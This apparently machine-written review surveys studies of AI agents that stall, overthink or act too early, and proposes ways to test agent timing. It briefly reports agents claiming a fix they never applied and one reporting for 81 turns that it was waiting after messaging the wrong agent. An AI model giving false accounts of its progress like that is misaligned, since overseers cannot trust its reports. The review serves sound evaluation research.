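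- **Analysis paralysis:** the agent wonders what it should do and considers rewriting the code, but the same error keeps coming back.
- **Rogue actions:** the agent sends several edits at once, without waiting to see what the first one does.
- **Premature disengagement:** the agent announces that the error is fixed and ends the task without applying the fix.

All three examples score 10, but the agent delays only in the first. In the other two it acts or finishes too soon, so a high score does not necessarily mean that an agent was slow to act.

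To check the judge, four experts scored 20 traces by hand. Their scores correlated strongly with the judge's, but 20 traces is only about one per model.

Models with higher scores solved fewer problems. Among reasoning models, each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Among other models, the difference was about 16 percentage points. Reasoning models averaged 3.5, about 1.6 times the other models' average of 2.2. The study incorrectly describes this ratio as "nearly three times".

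OpenAI's o1 had a higher average overthinking score at low reasoning effort (2.8) than at high (2.4), so a high score does not simply mean a lot of reasoning. The format of tool calls seemed to matter more. When o1 could use its built-in tool-calling format, its score fell from 2.4 to 1.05 and its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. Some apparent overthinking may therefore come from an awkward harness.

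Cuadron and colleagues also used the score to choose between several attempts at the same problem:

| o1 attempts | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One at low effort | 21.0% | $400 |
| Two at low effort, keeping the one with the lower score | 27.3% | $800 |
| Three at low effort, keeping the one with the lowest score | 30.3% | $1,200 |
| One at high effort | 29.1% | $1,400 |

The paper describes the second row as an improvement of almost 30% with 43% lower costs, but these figures have different baselines. The improvement is over a single low-effort attempt, which costs half as much, and the saving is relative to the high-effort attempt, which solved slightly more problems. The costs also exclude the judge, which would add to them.

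### Hard tasks produce both planning and failure

The correlation between overthinking and failure comes mainly from comparing different models. The published statistics for the non-reasoning models are consistent with a regression on about six points, so each point is probably one model's average. Smaller models had higher overthinking scores, and they would likely solve fewer problems however they divided their time between planning and acting.

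Task difficulty creates a similar problem within a single model, since a hard bug can lead to both more planning and more failures. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) compared 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. The second comparison removes the effect of difficulty but not ability, because stronger agents may both take more steps and solve more tasks.

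A better comparison uses repeated runs of one model on one task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two tasks ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second task once. A monitor could ignore the traces and rate every run of the second task as risky. Given a random failed run and a random successful run, it would rank the pair correctly, with the failed run as riskier, 90% of the time if ties count as half. But it would do no better than guessing when both runs came from the same task.

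The same pattern held in their full data. A predictor that used only the difficulty of each task scored up to 94.5% on this measure. Monitors that used the early part of a run scored only 50% to 55% at telling apart runs of the same task by the same model. The researchers estimate that a monitor would need to score about 84% to 93% for stopping runs early to save resources. A count of searches or planning steps could therefore look like an excellent warning sign while mostly identifying hard tasks.

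Cuadron and colleagues' selection result is more convincing than their correlation, because it compares attempts by the same model at the same problem. Choosing one of two attempts at random would have solved about 21% of the problems, so the score helped pick the better attempt. The reason is less clear, because the study does not break the gain down by pattern. The judge may simply have rejected attempts in which the agent quit without applying a fix, which would raise the success rate even if excessive planning never caused a failure.

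### Repeated searches and tests

The overthinking score is designed to ignore repeated tool calls. In one of the judge's examples, an agent applies the same failed fix three times and scores 0 because it waits for a response each time. The agent that ran 45 forecasts in EnterpriseArena would probably also score close to 0, so we can learn almost nothing from the study about agents that call tools too often.

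*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured repeated calls in 1,200 traces from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and from a simpler open-source agent running three different models. In 64% to 92% of tasks, depending on the setup, agents reread code they had already retrieved. In 50% to 83% of tasks, they reran the same tests without changing the code in between.

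These repeats were common but fairly cheap. Rereading accounted for 5% to 11% of a task's cost, and rerunning tests for at most about 5%. In one task, Claude Code ran the same test eight times and got the same missing-module error each time, but still fixed the bug.

The harness caused some of the repetition. Claude Code sends helper agents to explore the program, and they return summaries instead of code, so the main agent often has to reopen the same files before editing them. This explains half of Claude Code's rereading. The simpler agent edited files through commands that gave little feedback, so it often reread a file to find the right line or check that an edit had worked. A rule that penalised all rereading would discourage some useful checks.

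In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) built automatic detectors for search loops and repeated reading, based on the idea of analysis paralysis, and applied them to 2,500 runs of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode. Search loops were the most consistent warning sign, but the researchers treat them as a clue that a task is difficult, not as an explanation of why a particular run failed.

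### Reading before the first edit

In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, reading before editing was associated with success, although it often looks like stalling. Agents that made their first edit later solved more tasks (the correlation was 0.68), and those that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). One agent running Claude Opus 4.5 made its first edit around step 9 on average, while one running the much older Claude 3 Opus began editing immediately.

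These correlations are across 19 agents, so differences in model strength may again explain much of them. They still suggest that a long initial period of reading is a poor reason to interrupt a coding agent.

The amount of reading also hardly depended on the task. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet kept reading until about step 9 or 10 whether the fix was large or small. An agent that weighed the value of information would presumably read less when the fix was obvious. Reading about the same amount each time may therefore be too much for easy tasks and too little for hard ones, even if it works well on average.

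### Newer coding models

*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026), the largest recent study, analysed 143,209 runs by 117 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On a shared set of 110 tasks, Opus 5 took 47.6 actions on average and GPT-5.6 Sol took 12.8.

On one task that both models solved in all five attempts, Opus 5 averaged 67 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol about 12. Opus 5 made many narrow searches, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked for as many as 800 lines of a file at once. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent has read, and Opus 5's higher count does not mean that it was stalling.

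Badertdinov and Golubev also measured what happens when a model reasons harder. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at several effort settings and counted its "unproductive tail", meaning the actions it took after its last successful edit or passing test:

| Average per run | Low effort | Highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 31.3 | 54.4 |
| Exploring and reading | 14.4 | 27.1 |
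| Editing files | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| Running tests | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Unproductive tail | 6.1 | 5.6 |

At higher effort, the agent read far more but also edited more, and its unproductive tail did not clearly change. It also reviewed its changes after the last edit in 67% of runs, up from 13%.

However, the tail can miss stalling. It does not include excessive reading before the first edit. It also leaves out reruns of a test that keeps passing, because each pass counts as productive. Badertdinov and Golubev did not examine the models' written reasoning, so their analysis would also miss planning without tool calls and reasoning that continues after the choice is stable.

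### How coding agents fail

*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined failed runs by five capable models, including GPT-5, in two widely used harnesses. In 60% to 69% of the failures, the agent edited the right functions but got the fix wrong. This is evidence against the idea that capable coding agents often read and plan until they run out of steps, which would leave many failed runs with no relevant edit.

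The researchers looked more closely at 914 failures of this kind. In 29% of them, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits survived in the final version. In five runs, the agent wrote exactly the fix that the project's developers had used and later undid it. All five of those earlier versions passed when the researchers submitted them. These agents needed to stop editing sooner.

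Only 16 of the 914 failures fell into the category "Understood But No Edit". This is a poor estimate of how often agents never act, because Kim and colleagues included only runs that edited the right place. They also excluded runs that ended before producing a readable edit.

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs on tasks in a computer terminal, mostly with models from 2025. They looked for the error that decided each run, and human annotators checked every label. This error typically came at step 7 of 27. The most common cause, at 31%, was acting on an assumption that the agent had not checked. In one run, a command to enter a project's folder failed without any message. One more check at the start would have caught this, but the agent assumed the command had worked, built a whole website in the wrong place and discovered the problem 21 steps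 later.

Zhao and colleagues do not list excessive analysis among the causes of failure. In 28% of failed runs, once the run could no longer succeed, the agent mainly ran useless checks, typically for about nine steps. These checks fit the definition of stalling, but they followed the failure rather than causing it. Agents wasted more steps repairing the wrong problem.

The agents also often did not respond to warnings. Before the point of no return, they responded to at least one sign of error in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. Some agents in failed runs may have understood the warning and done nothing, while others may not have noticed it.

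A direct mismatch between what an agent writes and what it does seems to be rare. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which reviews earlier trace studies, Bouzenia and Pradel found such mismatches in only 0.5% to 4.8% of steps, but they were strongly associated with failure.

### Deciding whether to continue, act or finish

Studies of other kinds of task come closer to isolating the decision to stop gathering information. Cao and Liu (2026), in *PSE*, studied agents carrying out business workflows in areas such as sales and finance. They divided an agent's work among three roles that different models could fill. The planner decides whether to search for more tools, use one or finish. A second model selects the tool, and a third fills in its inputs.

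With Claude Opus 5.5 in all three roles, the agent completed 33% of 600 tasks. Cao and Liu then put the weaker Claude Haiku 5.5 in one role at a time. Success fell to 19% when Haiku planned, 26% when it selected tools and 23% when it filled in the inputs. The paper's text gives slightly different totals, but planning still matters most. Each task ran only once, so the four-point gap between the planning and input roles is not very reliable.

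This experiment shows how much success depends on the planner's ability, but not how often planners stall. A weak planner might search for too long, act too early or finish before the work is done, and any of these would lower the success rate.

Giving the agents workflow instructions and a list of the tools needed raised Opus 5.5's score from 33% to 55% and Haiku 5.5's from 14% to 38%. The agents no longer had to search for tools. Some poor decisions about when to search may therefore come from not knowing the procedure, much as the agents in the protein experiment repeated measurements when they had run out of new variants to try.

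*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called HORIZON and sorts failures in web, operating-system, robotics and database tasks into seven categories. It attributes 72.5% of the failures to problems that arise while the agent is working, including bad plans, misunderstood instructions and earlier mistakes that build up. HORIZON has no category for deciding badly when to stop, so the 72.5% does not measure how many failures that caused. The paper classifies an endless exchange of messages between two agents as a planning error, and a failed click that an agent keeps repeating as an accumulation of earlier errors.

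Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give a rougher but more relevant estimate from 95 failed runs by teams of agents that were mostly answering questions. Agents repeated steps in 33 runs and ended too early in 22, and some runs had both problems. The researchers judged that a rule for detecting stalls or ending the run would have been the most direct remedy in 14 runs (15%). A language model assigned these labels, and nobody has measured how well they agree with human judgment.

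In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence against the agents' mistake before they failed. In 41 of these, no agent mentioned the evidence. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on, which makes these runs the clearest candidates for a knowing-doing gap.

The paper also describes a case that is closer to disengagement than to stalling. An agent had to ask a colleague where to find a code repository. It sent the question to the wrong person and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

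### What developers try to adjust

Developers of deployed agents use instructions to correct both too much analysis and too little. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5 has a section on controlling "agentic eagerness". For an agent that gathers too much context, it suggests lower reasoning effort, clear conditions for ending a search, or a fixed budget of tool calls. For an agent that gives up too soon, it suggests an instruction to keep going until the task is complete.

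Anthropic's prompting guidance also offers one instruction for Claude to make changes by default and an opposite one for it to wait until the user clearly asks for them. Under the second instruction, an agent may know exactly what to change and still be right to wait for approval. An evaluator therefore needs to know an agent's instructions before treating a lack of edits as stalling.

This guidance shows that both companies expect users to want to adjust how readily an agent acts. It is not evidence of how often agents misjudge when to act, because a developer may write an instruction to address a rare but annoying problem or to accommodate users' different preferences.

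Instructions may also matter less for stronger models. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared two harnesses, one with about 350 characters of instructions and the other with about 5,600, including a detailed workflow. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's solve rate was 19 percentage points higher in the second harness, but the newer Claude 4 Sonnet's was only 4 points higher. The harnesses also differ in their tools, so the instructions may not explain all of the gain.

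Hu and colleagues tested instructions to reduce repeated reading, scripts and tests. General guidance written by people cut the cost of a task by 8% to 42%, depending on the agent and the set of tasks. Guidance that agents wrote from their own traces saved at most 22%, partly because it was too closely tied to particular runs. Giving agents a better tool for searching code did not reliably reduce rereading, and in one case it raised costs by 28%.

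## How to test for stalling without rewarding haste

If a test scenario has a known last moment when acting would still help, an evaluator can use the trace to check whether the agent had enough information to act in time. If it did but still acted late, the evaluator can rerun the scenario with small changes to look for the cause.

Researchers already use most of the techniques needed to test for stalling without rewarding haste, though usually for other purposes. The idea of combining them into such a test is an inference from their work.

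### Five measures from one trace

Suppose the kettle shop moves to a supplier that takes four weeks to deliver, and its stock will run out at the end of week 9. An order placed at the start of week 6 arrives at the start of week 10, so that is the latest the agent can order without leaving the shop out of stock. The agent runs one forecast in each of the first three weeks, and by week 3 it has enough evidence to order 300 kettles. It runs six more forecasts in weeks 4 to 7 and places the order in week 8. The kettles arrive in week 12, after the shop has had nothing to sell for two weeks.

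After each forecast, the evaluator copies the conversation and makes the copy choose an order immediately. The copies choose 100 kettles after the first forecast, 200 after the second, and 300 after the third and every later one.

| Measure | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Delay between sufficient evidence and action | 5 weeks | Partly inference |
| Action before or after the last useful moment | 2 weeks after | Established practice |
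| Calls that repeat earlier inputs | 4 of 9 | Established practice |
| Calls that left the forced choice unchanged | 6 of 9 | Inference from an established technique |
| Cost compared with a fair reference policy | $1,400 more | Established practice |

The last figure assumes that the shop sells 70 kettles a week at a profit of $10 each, and that the reference policy orders in week 4 and loses no sales.

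An evaluator should report the two timing measures separately. The agent waited five weeks after it had enough evidence, but only the last two weeks cost the shop any sales. If it had ordered in week 6, it would have waited three weeks and lost nothing.

The hardest part is deciding when the agent had enough evidence to act. *From Evidence to Action* does this for tasks with clear requirements. For instance, before an agent refunds a charge, it must establish that the charge is a duplicate and that the customer is eligible. A ledger records when the agent learned each fact and which charge it concerned, and a program checks the run without reading the model's reasoning. The paper uses the ledger to catch actions that come too early. An evaluator could also use it to detect stalling, by measuring how long the agent takes to act after the last required fact is recorded.

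Forecasts seldom settle a question outright. In these cases, the evaluator can feed the agent's own observations to a fair reference policy and note the first week in which the policy would order. However, Deb and Krishnan's reference policy in STOCKTAKE uses the true odds, so it may reach high confidence sooner than any agent reasonably could. A safer test would run the policy with several rough estimates of the odds and report a range of dates.

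A call counts as a repeat only if its inputs and the underlying data are both unchanged, since a stock count on Tuesday can differ from one on Monday. Four of the nine forecasts were repeats by this definition. Two more are not counted because the agent changed an assumption about the weather.

*ET-Agent* (2026) uses a broader definition of redundancy. A language model reads the trace along with the correct answer and marks a call as redundant if its result repeats earlier content, goes unused or does not contribute to the answer. That is too strict for a test of stalling, because a check that finds no problem may have been worth making even if it contributes nothing to the final answer.

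### Forcing a choice without disturbing the run

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that keep searching when their search tool has stopped working. Each agent had eight actions to answer a question. In one condition, every search returned an unrelated paragraph. After each search, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the agent in the copy whether the result was useful, then discarded the copy so that the question could not influence the run.

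The agents whose judgments were recorded rated these results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one unprompted. When forced to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

This is some of the most direct evidence that agents keep gathering information when they would do better to act. But the basic instructions did not mention the limit of eight actions or warn that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search was more reasonable than it looks. When the researchers stated both, three small models answered far more often, though mostly with their last available action.

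A call also wasn't necessarily wasted just because the agent's forced choice stayed the same after it. A forecast with a one in ten chance of revealing a collapse in demand may be worth running, even though it usually won't change the decision. To judge the call fairly, the evaluator needs to know what the agent would have done if the result had been different.

To find out, an evaluator can use the method in *When Failures Propagate* (2026), which replaces a piece of evidence partway through a run and lets the agent continue to see how it actually responds. In the shop, the evaluator could replace the fourth forecast with the lowest sales figure the records make plausible. If the agent would still order 300 kettles, the forecast could not have changed its decision. If it would order fewer, the evaluator has to weigh the chance of a forecast that low against the cost of waiting another week.

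The agent may also ignore the altered forecast because it reacts too weakly to evidence. Running the reference policy on the same altered figures would reveal this. If the policy changes its order and the agent doesn't, the forecast was worth running and the agent failed to use it.

### Does the agent follow the evidence or the deadline?

An agent can act in time by accident, for example because it always waits until the last moment. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues compared how often agents at the same step of a run answered in two cases: when every result so far had been useless, and when the latest result was useless but an earlier one had been useful. The first rate is higher if agents stop because useless results have piled up, and the two rates are equal if agents stop based only on how far into the run they are.

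For the four open models without extra help, the difference was between −0.02 and −0.11. The researchers then tried a harness that, after five useless results in a row, removed every option except answering. This necessarily raised the difference, to between 0.33 and 0.37, and it also raised the models' success rates.

Success rates alone would not have shown how differently the agents behaved. Qwen3-8B averaged a success rate of 46.4% when told its limit of eight actions and 47.4% when the harness enforced it. But when the researchers doubled the limit, the small models that were told the limit answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made about twice as many calls with a failing tool and were no more successful. When the harness enforced the stopping rule, the small models answered at the same point as before.

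An evaluator could adapt this to the kettle shop by changing one date at a time. The decisive sales figures arrive in week 3 in some runs and week 5 in others, with the deadline fixed at week 6. In a third set of runs, the figures arrive in week 3 and the deadline is week 12. An agent that follows the evidence will order earlier when the figures arrive earlier, while one that waits for the deadline will order later when the deadline is later.

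Waiting until the deadline is harmless if the date is certain and further analysis carries no penalty, but it becomes dangerous when delivery times vary, as they do for funding requests in EnterpriseArena.

### Finding the cause

An evaluator who finds a late action can return to an earlier point in the run and continue it under several conditions, as Pan and colleagues did in Business Arena. The table gives invented results for the kettle agent, continued 20 times from week 3 under each condition.

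| Change in week 3 | Runs that ordered by week 6 | What an improvement would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | |
| An irrelevant message | 5 | Any interruption prompts the agent to act |
| The correct diagnosis: stock will run out at the end of week 9 | 6 | The agent had misread the situation |
| The deadline: an order after week 6 will arrive too late | 7 | The agent had not worked out the deadline |
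| No forecasting tool | 16 | The option of another forecast was delaying the order |
| The correct action: order 300 kettles now | 19 | The agent can place the order once it has a decision |

The agent probably understood the problem and the deadline but kept forecasting because nothing stopped it. Limiting the number of forecasts would be a sensible fix to try. The small differences between the first four rows could easily be due to chance.

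Qwen3.5-397B's run in EnterpriseArena would probably show a different pattern. Its forecasts were misleading, so an accurate account of its loans might have helped the model more than removing the forecasting tool.

*Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) uses an irrelevant message as a placebo in tests of security agents. For each version of a task, it runs the agent without a message, with a helpful message and with the placebo. The timing is the same in each case and does not depend on how well the run is going. Without the placebo, an evaluator might credit the diagnosis in the helpful message for an effect that any interruption would have had.

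Telling the agent the correct action mainly tests whether it can carry that action out, since most models follow direct instructions. The test is most informative when the agent still fails, because that points to a malformed tool call or a missing permission. The evaluator should also try a wrong instruction, such as ordering 30 kettles. If the agent follows that just as readily, its success with the right instruction is not evidence of good judgment.

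Zhang and colleagues' enforced rule provides the evidence for removing a tool. When the search tool was failing, the rule raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 40% to 51%. Stating the same rule in the prompt worked less well, and the small models did not stop in response to the evidence even when the prompt showed them a running count of useless results. Apparently, those agents did not reliably go from judging the evidence to making a decision, and the harness supplied that step by enforcing the rule.

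But the rule suited the experiment, because the search tool either recovered within three failures or did not recover at all, so it made sense to give up after five useless results. With a tool that recovers later, the rule can stop an agent just before a useful result. In the shop, the evaluator should check the size of the order as well as its date. If the agent orders promptly without forecasts but asks for only 100 kettles, the forecasts were helping it order enough.

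Changing one thing may not reveal why an agent stalls if it has two problems. An agent that has misread its stock and overlooked the delivery time may need both facts before it orders. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) addresses a similar difficulty in agents' memory systems by replacing progressively more of the system with a perfect version and measuring how accuracy changes. The paper uses the results to identify a likely stage of failure, "not as an exact causal decomposition". Evaluators of stalling should be equally cautious, and should test the diagnosis and the deadline together as well as separately.

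A change that fails to help does not rule out the suspected cause either, because interrupting an agent can disrupt it. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) estimated that intervening only in runs that were going to fail would raise success by just 3 to 8 percentage points. Running the task twice and keeping the better attempt, with perfect knowledge of which was better, gained 11 to 17 points. It may therefore be worth supplying the missing information at the start of some runs, so that it doesn't interrupt the agent.

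Evaluators also need to avoid choosing an explanation to fit the results. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), the researchers assigned each run a failure type before they looked at the intervention results. They conclude that the failure type gives "partial, but not universal" information about which interventions will help. A diagnosis from these tests is therefore a reason to try a repair, but evaluators still have to check that the repair works.

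### Scenarios where waiting is right

A test that counts actions or rewards early ones would favour agents that act too soon, which is already a common problem. On tasks in *From Evidence to Action* that call for a single action, agents acted before they had the required evidence in 37% to 67% of the runs in which they acted. Nine of the ten combinations of model and harness acted correctly at least 93% of the time when they gathered the evidence first.

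In that study, GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66% of single-action runs in one harness and 29% in another, but it never acted in 1% of runs in the first and 37% in the second. Its success rate hardly changed, at 32.1% and 31.3%, so an evaluator who saw only the success rates would have missed the shift from haste to inaction.

Agents also skip questions that only a person can answer. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks such as rearranging a family dinner, where the user's preferred time was not in any of the connected services. In 29.5% of attempts at such tasks, the agent finished without asking the user for the information it needed. An agent trained to act sooner might do this more often.

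A fair test therefore needs scenarios that begin alike but call for different timing. In one version of the kettle scenario, the agent has enough evidence to decide in week 3, and nothing more is due before the deadline. In another, it learns in week 3 that a hotel will confirm a large order in week 5. It loses nothing by waiting for the news and can still order by week 6. An agent that always orders immediately will do badly in the second version, and one that always runs more forecasts will do badly in the first. Scoring the two versions together, as *AgentAbstain* does for acting and holding back, keeps both agents from scoring well.

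A test should include some scenarios where the right decision is to issue no order. *From Evidence to Action* has 175 such cases out of 656, and the agent passes only if it investigates properly and then leaves things unchanged. Agents stopped before finishing the investigation in 22% to 63% of these runs. Without the requirement to investigate, many of those runs would have passed just because the agent stopped early.

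Even when waiting is right, an agent can check too often. In *Learning to Wait* (2025), an agent starts a job that takes an unpredictable amount of time. It can sleep for as long as it chooses or check whether the job is done. The score weighs the number of checks against the time lost by waiting too long. An evaluator could score an agent the same way while it waits for a delivery or a reply.

### Scripted agents as a check on the test

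Before testing a model, an evaluator should run an agent that does nothing, because some benchmarks reward inaction. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reported this problem in tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and an agent passes them if it leaves the records as they were. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o, and would pass 6% of the retail tasks.

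Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist for benchmark designers that covers this and other problems. Later researchers have adopted it. Yang and colleagues, for instance, report that *MultiVerse* meets 28 of the 33 items that apply to it. The checklist also recommends an automatic solver to show that the task is possible. In a test of stalling, the solver must be able to act by the last useful moment using only the information available to the agent. Otherwise, an agent's order may be late because of the scenario rather than because the agent stalled.

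A test of stalling would benefit from two more scripted agents. One runs a forecast every week and never orders, and the other places a standard order on the first day. If the forecasting agent scores well, the test rewards activity. If the agent that orders on the first day scores as well as the best models, the test cannot distinguish good timing from haste. EnterpriseArena may have this weakness, because its rules give an agent little reason to delay raising money.

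Pan and colleagues ran a similar check on Business Arena, comparing three rules for handling market events. One checked the signals before investing, one invested after every rumour, and one ignored events. The rule that checked signals finished $6,600 ahead of the one that followed rumours, which finished $17,300 ahead of the one that ignored events.

### When the clock stops for analysis

Many simulations pause while the model is thinking, so analysis cannot make an action late. *GameWorld* (2026), which tests agents on video games, can pause the game during each response so that the score reflects the quality of the agent's decisions, not the model's speed. But Zheng et al. (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, warn that testing in frozen environments can overestimate performance. In their simulation of rescue work, the situation keeps developing until the agent decides.

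Counting the time an agent spends generating responses can greatly lower its score on time-sensitive tasks. *ARE* (2025), which describes the software behind *Gaia2*, reports results on the same tasks under two clocks. One includes the agent's actual generation time, and the other counts every action as one second. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort completed none of the tasks under the first clock and 34.4% under the second, while Claude 4 Sonnet completed 8.2% and 26.7%. Slow generation therefore lowered both models' scores, but both still failed about two thirds or more of the tasks when every action counted as one second.

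Whether a game pauses while a model responds can change which of two models scores higher. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1 Sol with Jev, a much faster model that chooses from a list of actions. When the games paused, GPT-6.1 Sol did better in five of six types of game. When they kept running, it averaged 1.5 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds to respond, and Jev about half a second.

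An evaluator should run the same scenarios twice, once with the clock paused while the agent thinks and once with it running. If an agent acts in time only when the clock is paused, its thinking takes too long for the task. If it is late in both runs, speed is not the main problem. The running clock should exclude time lost to server failures, as *ARE* does, because an outage would otherwise look like hesitation.

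A few seconds of thinking make no difference to a shop whose orders take weeks to arrive, so in a business simulation the evaluator has to give each analysis a realistic duration, as E-Commerce Bench does.

### Why a price per call may not help

Charging for calls seems a simple way to discourage pointless analysis, but the price in EnterpriseArena is too low to matter. At $5,000 a call and 3.9 calls a month, Qwen3.5-397B would lose this much over the full 132 months:

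$5,000 × 3.9 × 132 ≈ $2.6 million

The best model in Han and colleagues' March tests averaged $78.8 million, about thirty times as much. The penalty also has no effect if the company fails, because every failed run scores zero. An agent that survives one run in five therefore faces an expected penalty of only $1,000 a call.

The potential benefit of a call is much larger than its price. Qwen3.5-397B's average score of $16.0 million came from a single surviving run out of five, so that run must have scored about $80 million. For such an agent, one more percentage point in its chance of survival is worth about $800,000, or 160 calls at full price. Checking the accounts often would be right if it had any real chance of preventing bankruptcy. Price is almost irrelevant, so the main objection to the agent's repeated forecasts is that they gave it no new information.

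A larger penalty for searching might not fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues told some agents that each search would subtract 0.05 from their reward and a correct answer would add 1. Eight searches would use up 40% of that reward, yet the three small models still answered at the deadline and did no better than when told only the limit. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, answered almost every question regardless of the evidence. Its success rate in that experiment was comparable to the enforced rule's, but the same habit would be risky where a hasty action does damage.

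The penalty for each tool call should reflect the money and time the call uses. If evaluators raise it further to punish stalling, they will also discourage useful checks. It is better to report separately how many calls could have changed the decision.

### Do only outcomes matter?

A shop owner could object that if two agents lose the same amount of money, it hardly matters why. Judging the process can also be unfair to an agent with unusual but effective habits. For example, Qwen3.5-9B usually kept its company in business in EnterpriseArena without predicting the cash shortage, and some successful coding agents make four times as many calls as others.

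The objection is right when the owner is only choosing between agents for a job that closely matches the test. Average results over enough runs are then the best guide, and a tidy trace should not make up for a worse outcome.

But an owner who wants to improve an agent needs to know the cause. Suppose one agent loses $1,400 because it misread the sales records, and another loses the same amount because it ran six pointless forecasts. A limit on forecasts could help the second agent but might prevent the first from discovering its mistake. Deb and Krishnan similarly argue that inventory agents need help with inference if they misread the situation, and help choosing a policy if they read it correctly but act badly. An agent whose only problem is slowness may need a different fix. In *The World Won't Wait*, between games, GPT-6.1 Sol studied Jev's failures and wrote instructions for it, which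 raised Jev's average score from 13.5 to 24.2 without slowing it down.

The reason an agent stops also matters when the limit changes. Under the original limit, agents that answered at the deadline did about as well as those with an enforced stopping rule. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the limit, the agents that relied on the deadline made many more calls without getting better results. A test with one fixed deadline would not have predicted that.

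Trace measures are more useful for choosing a repair than for training an agent or ranking it against others. An agent rewarded for avoiding repeated inputs could change the weather assumption before every forecast, score perfectly on that measure, and still not order the kettles until week 8.
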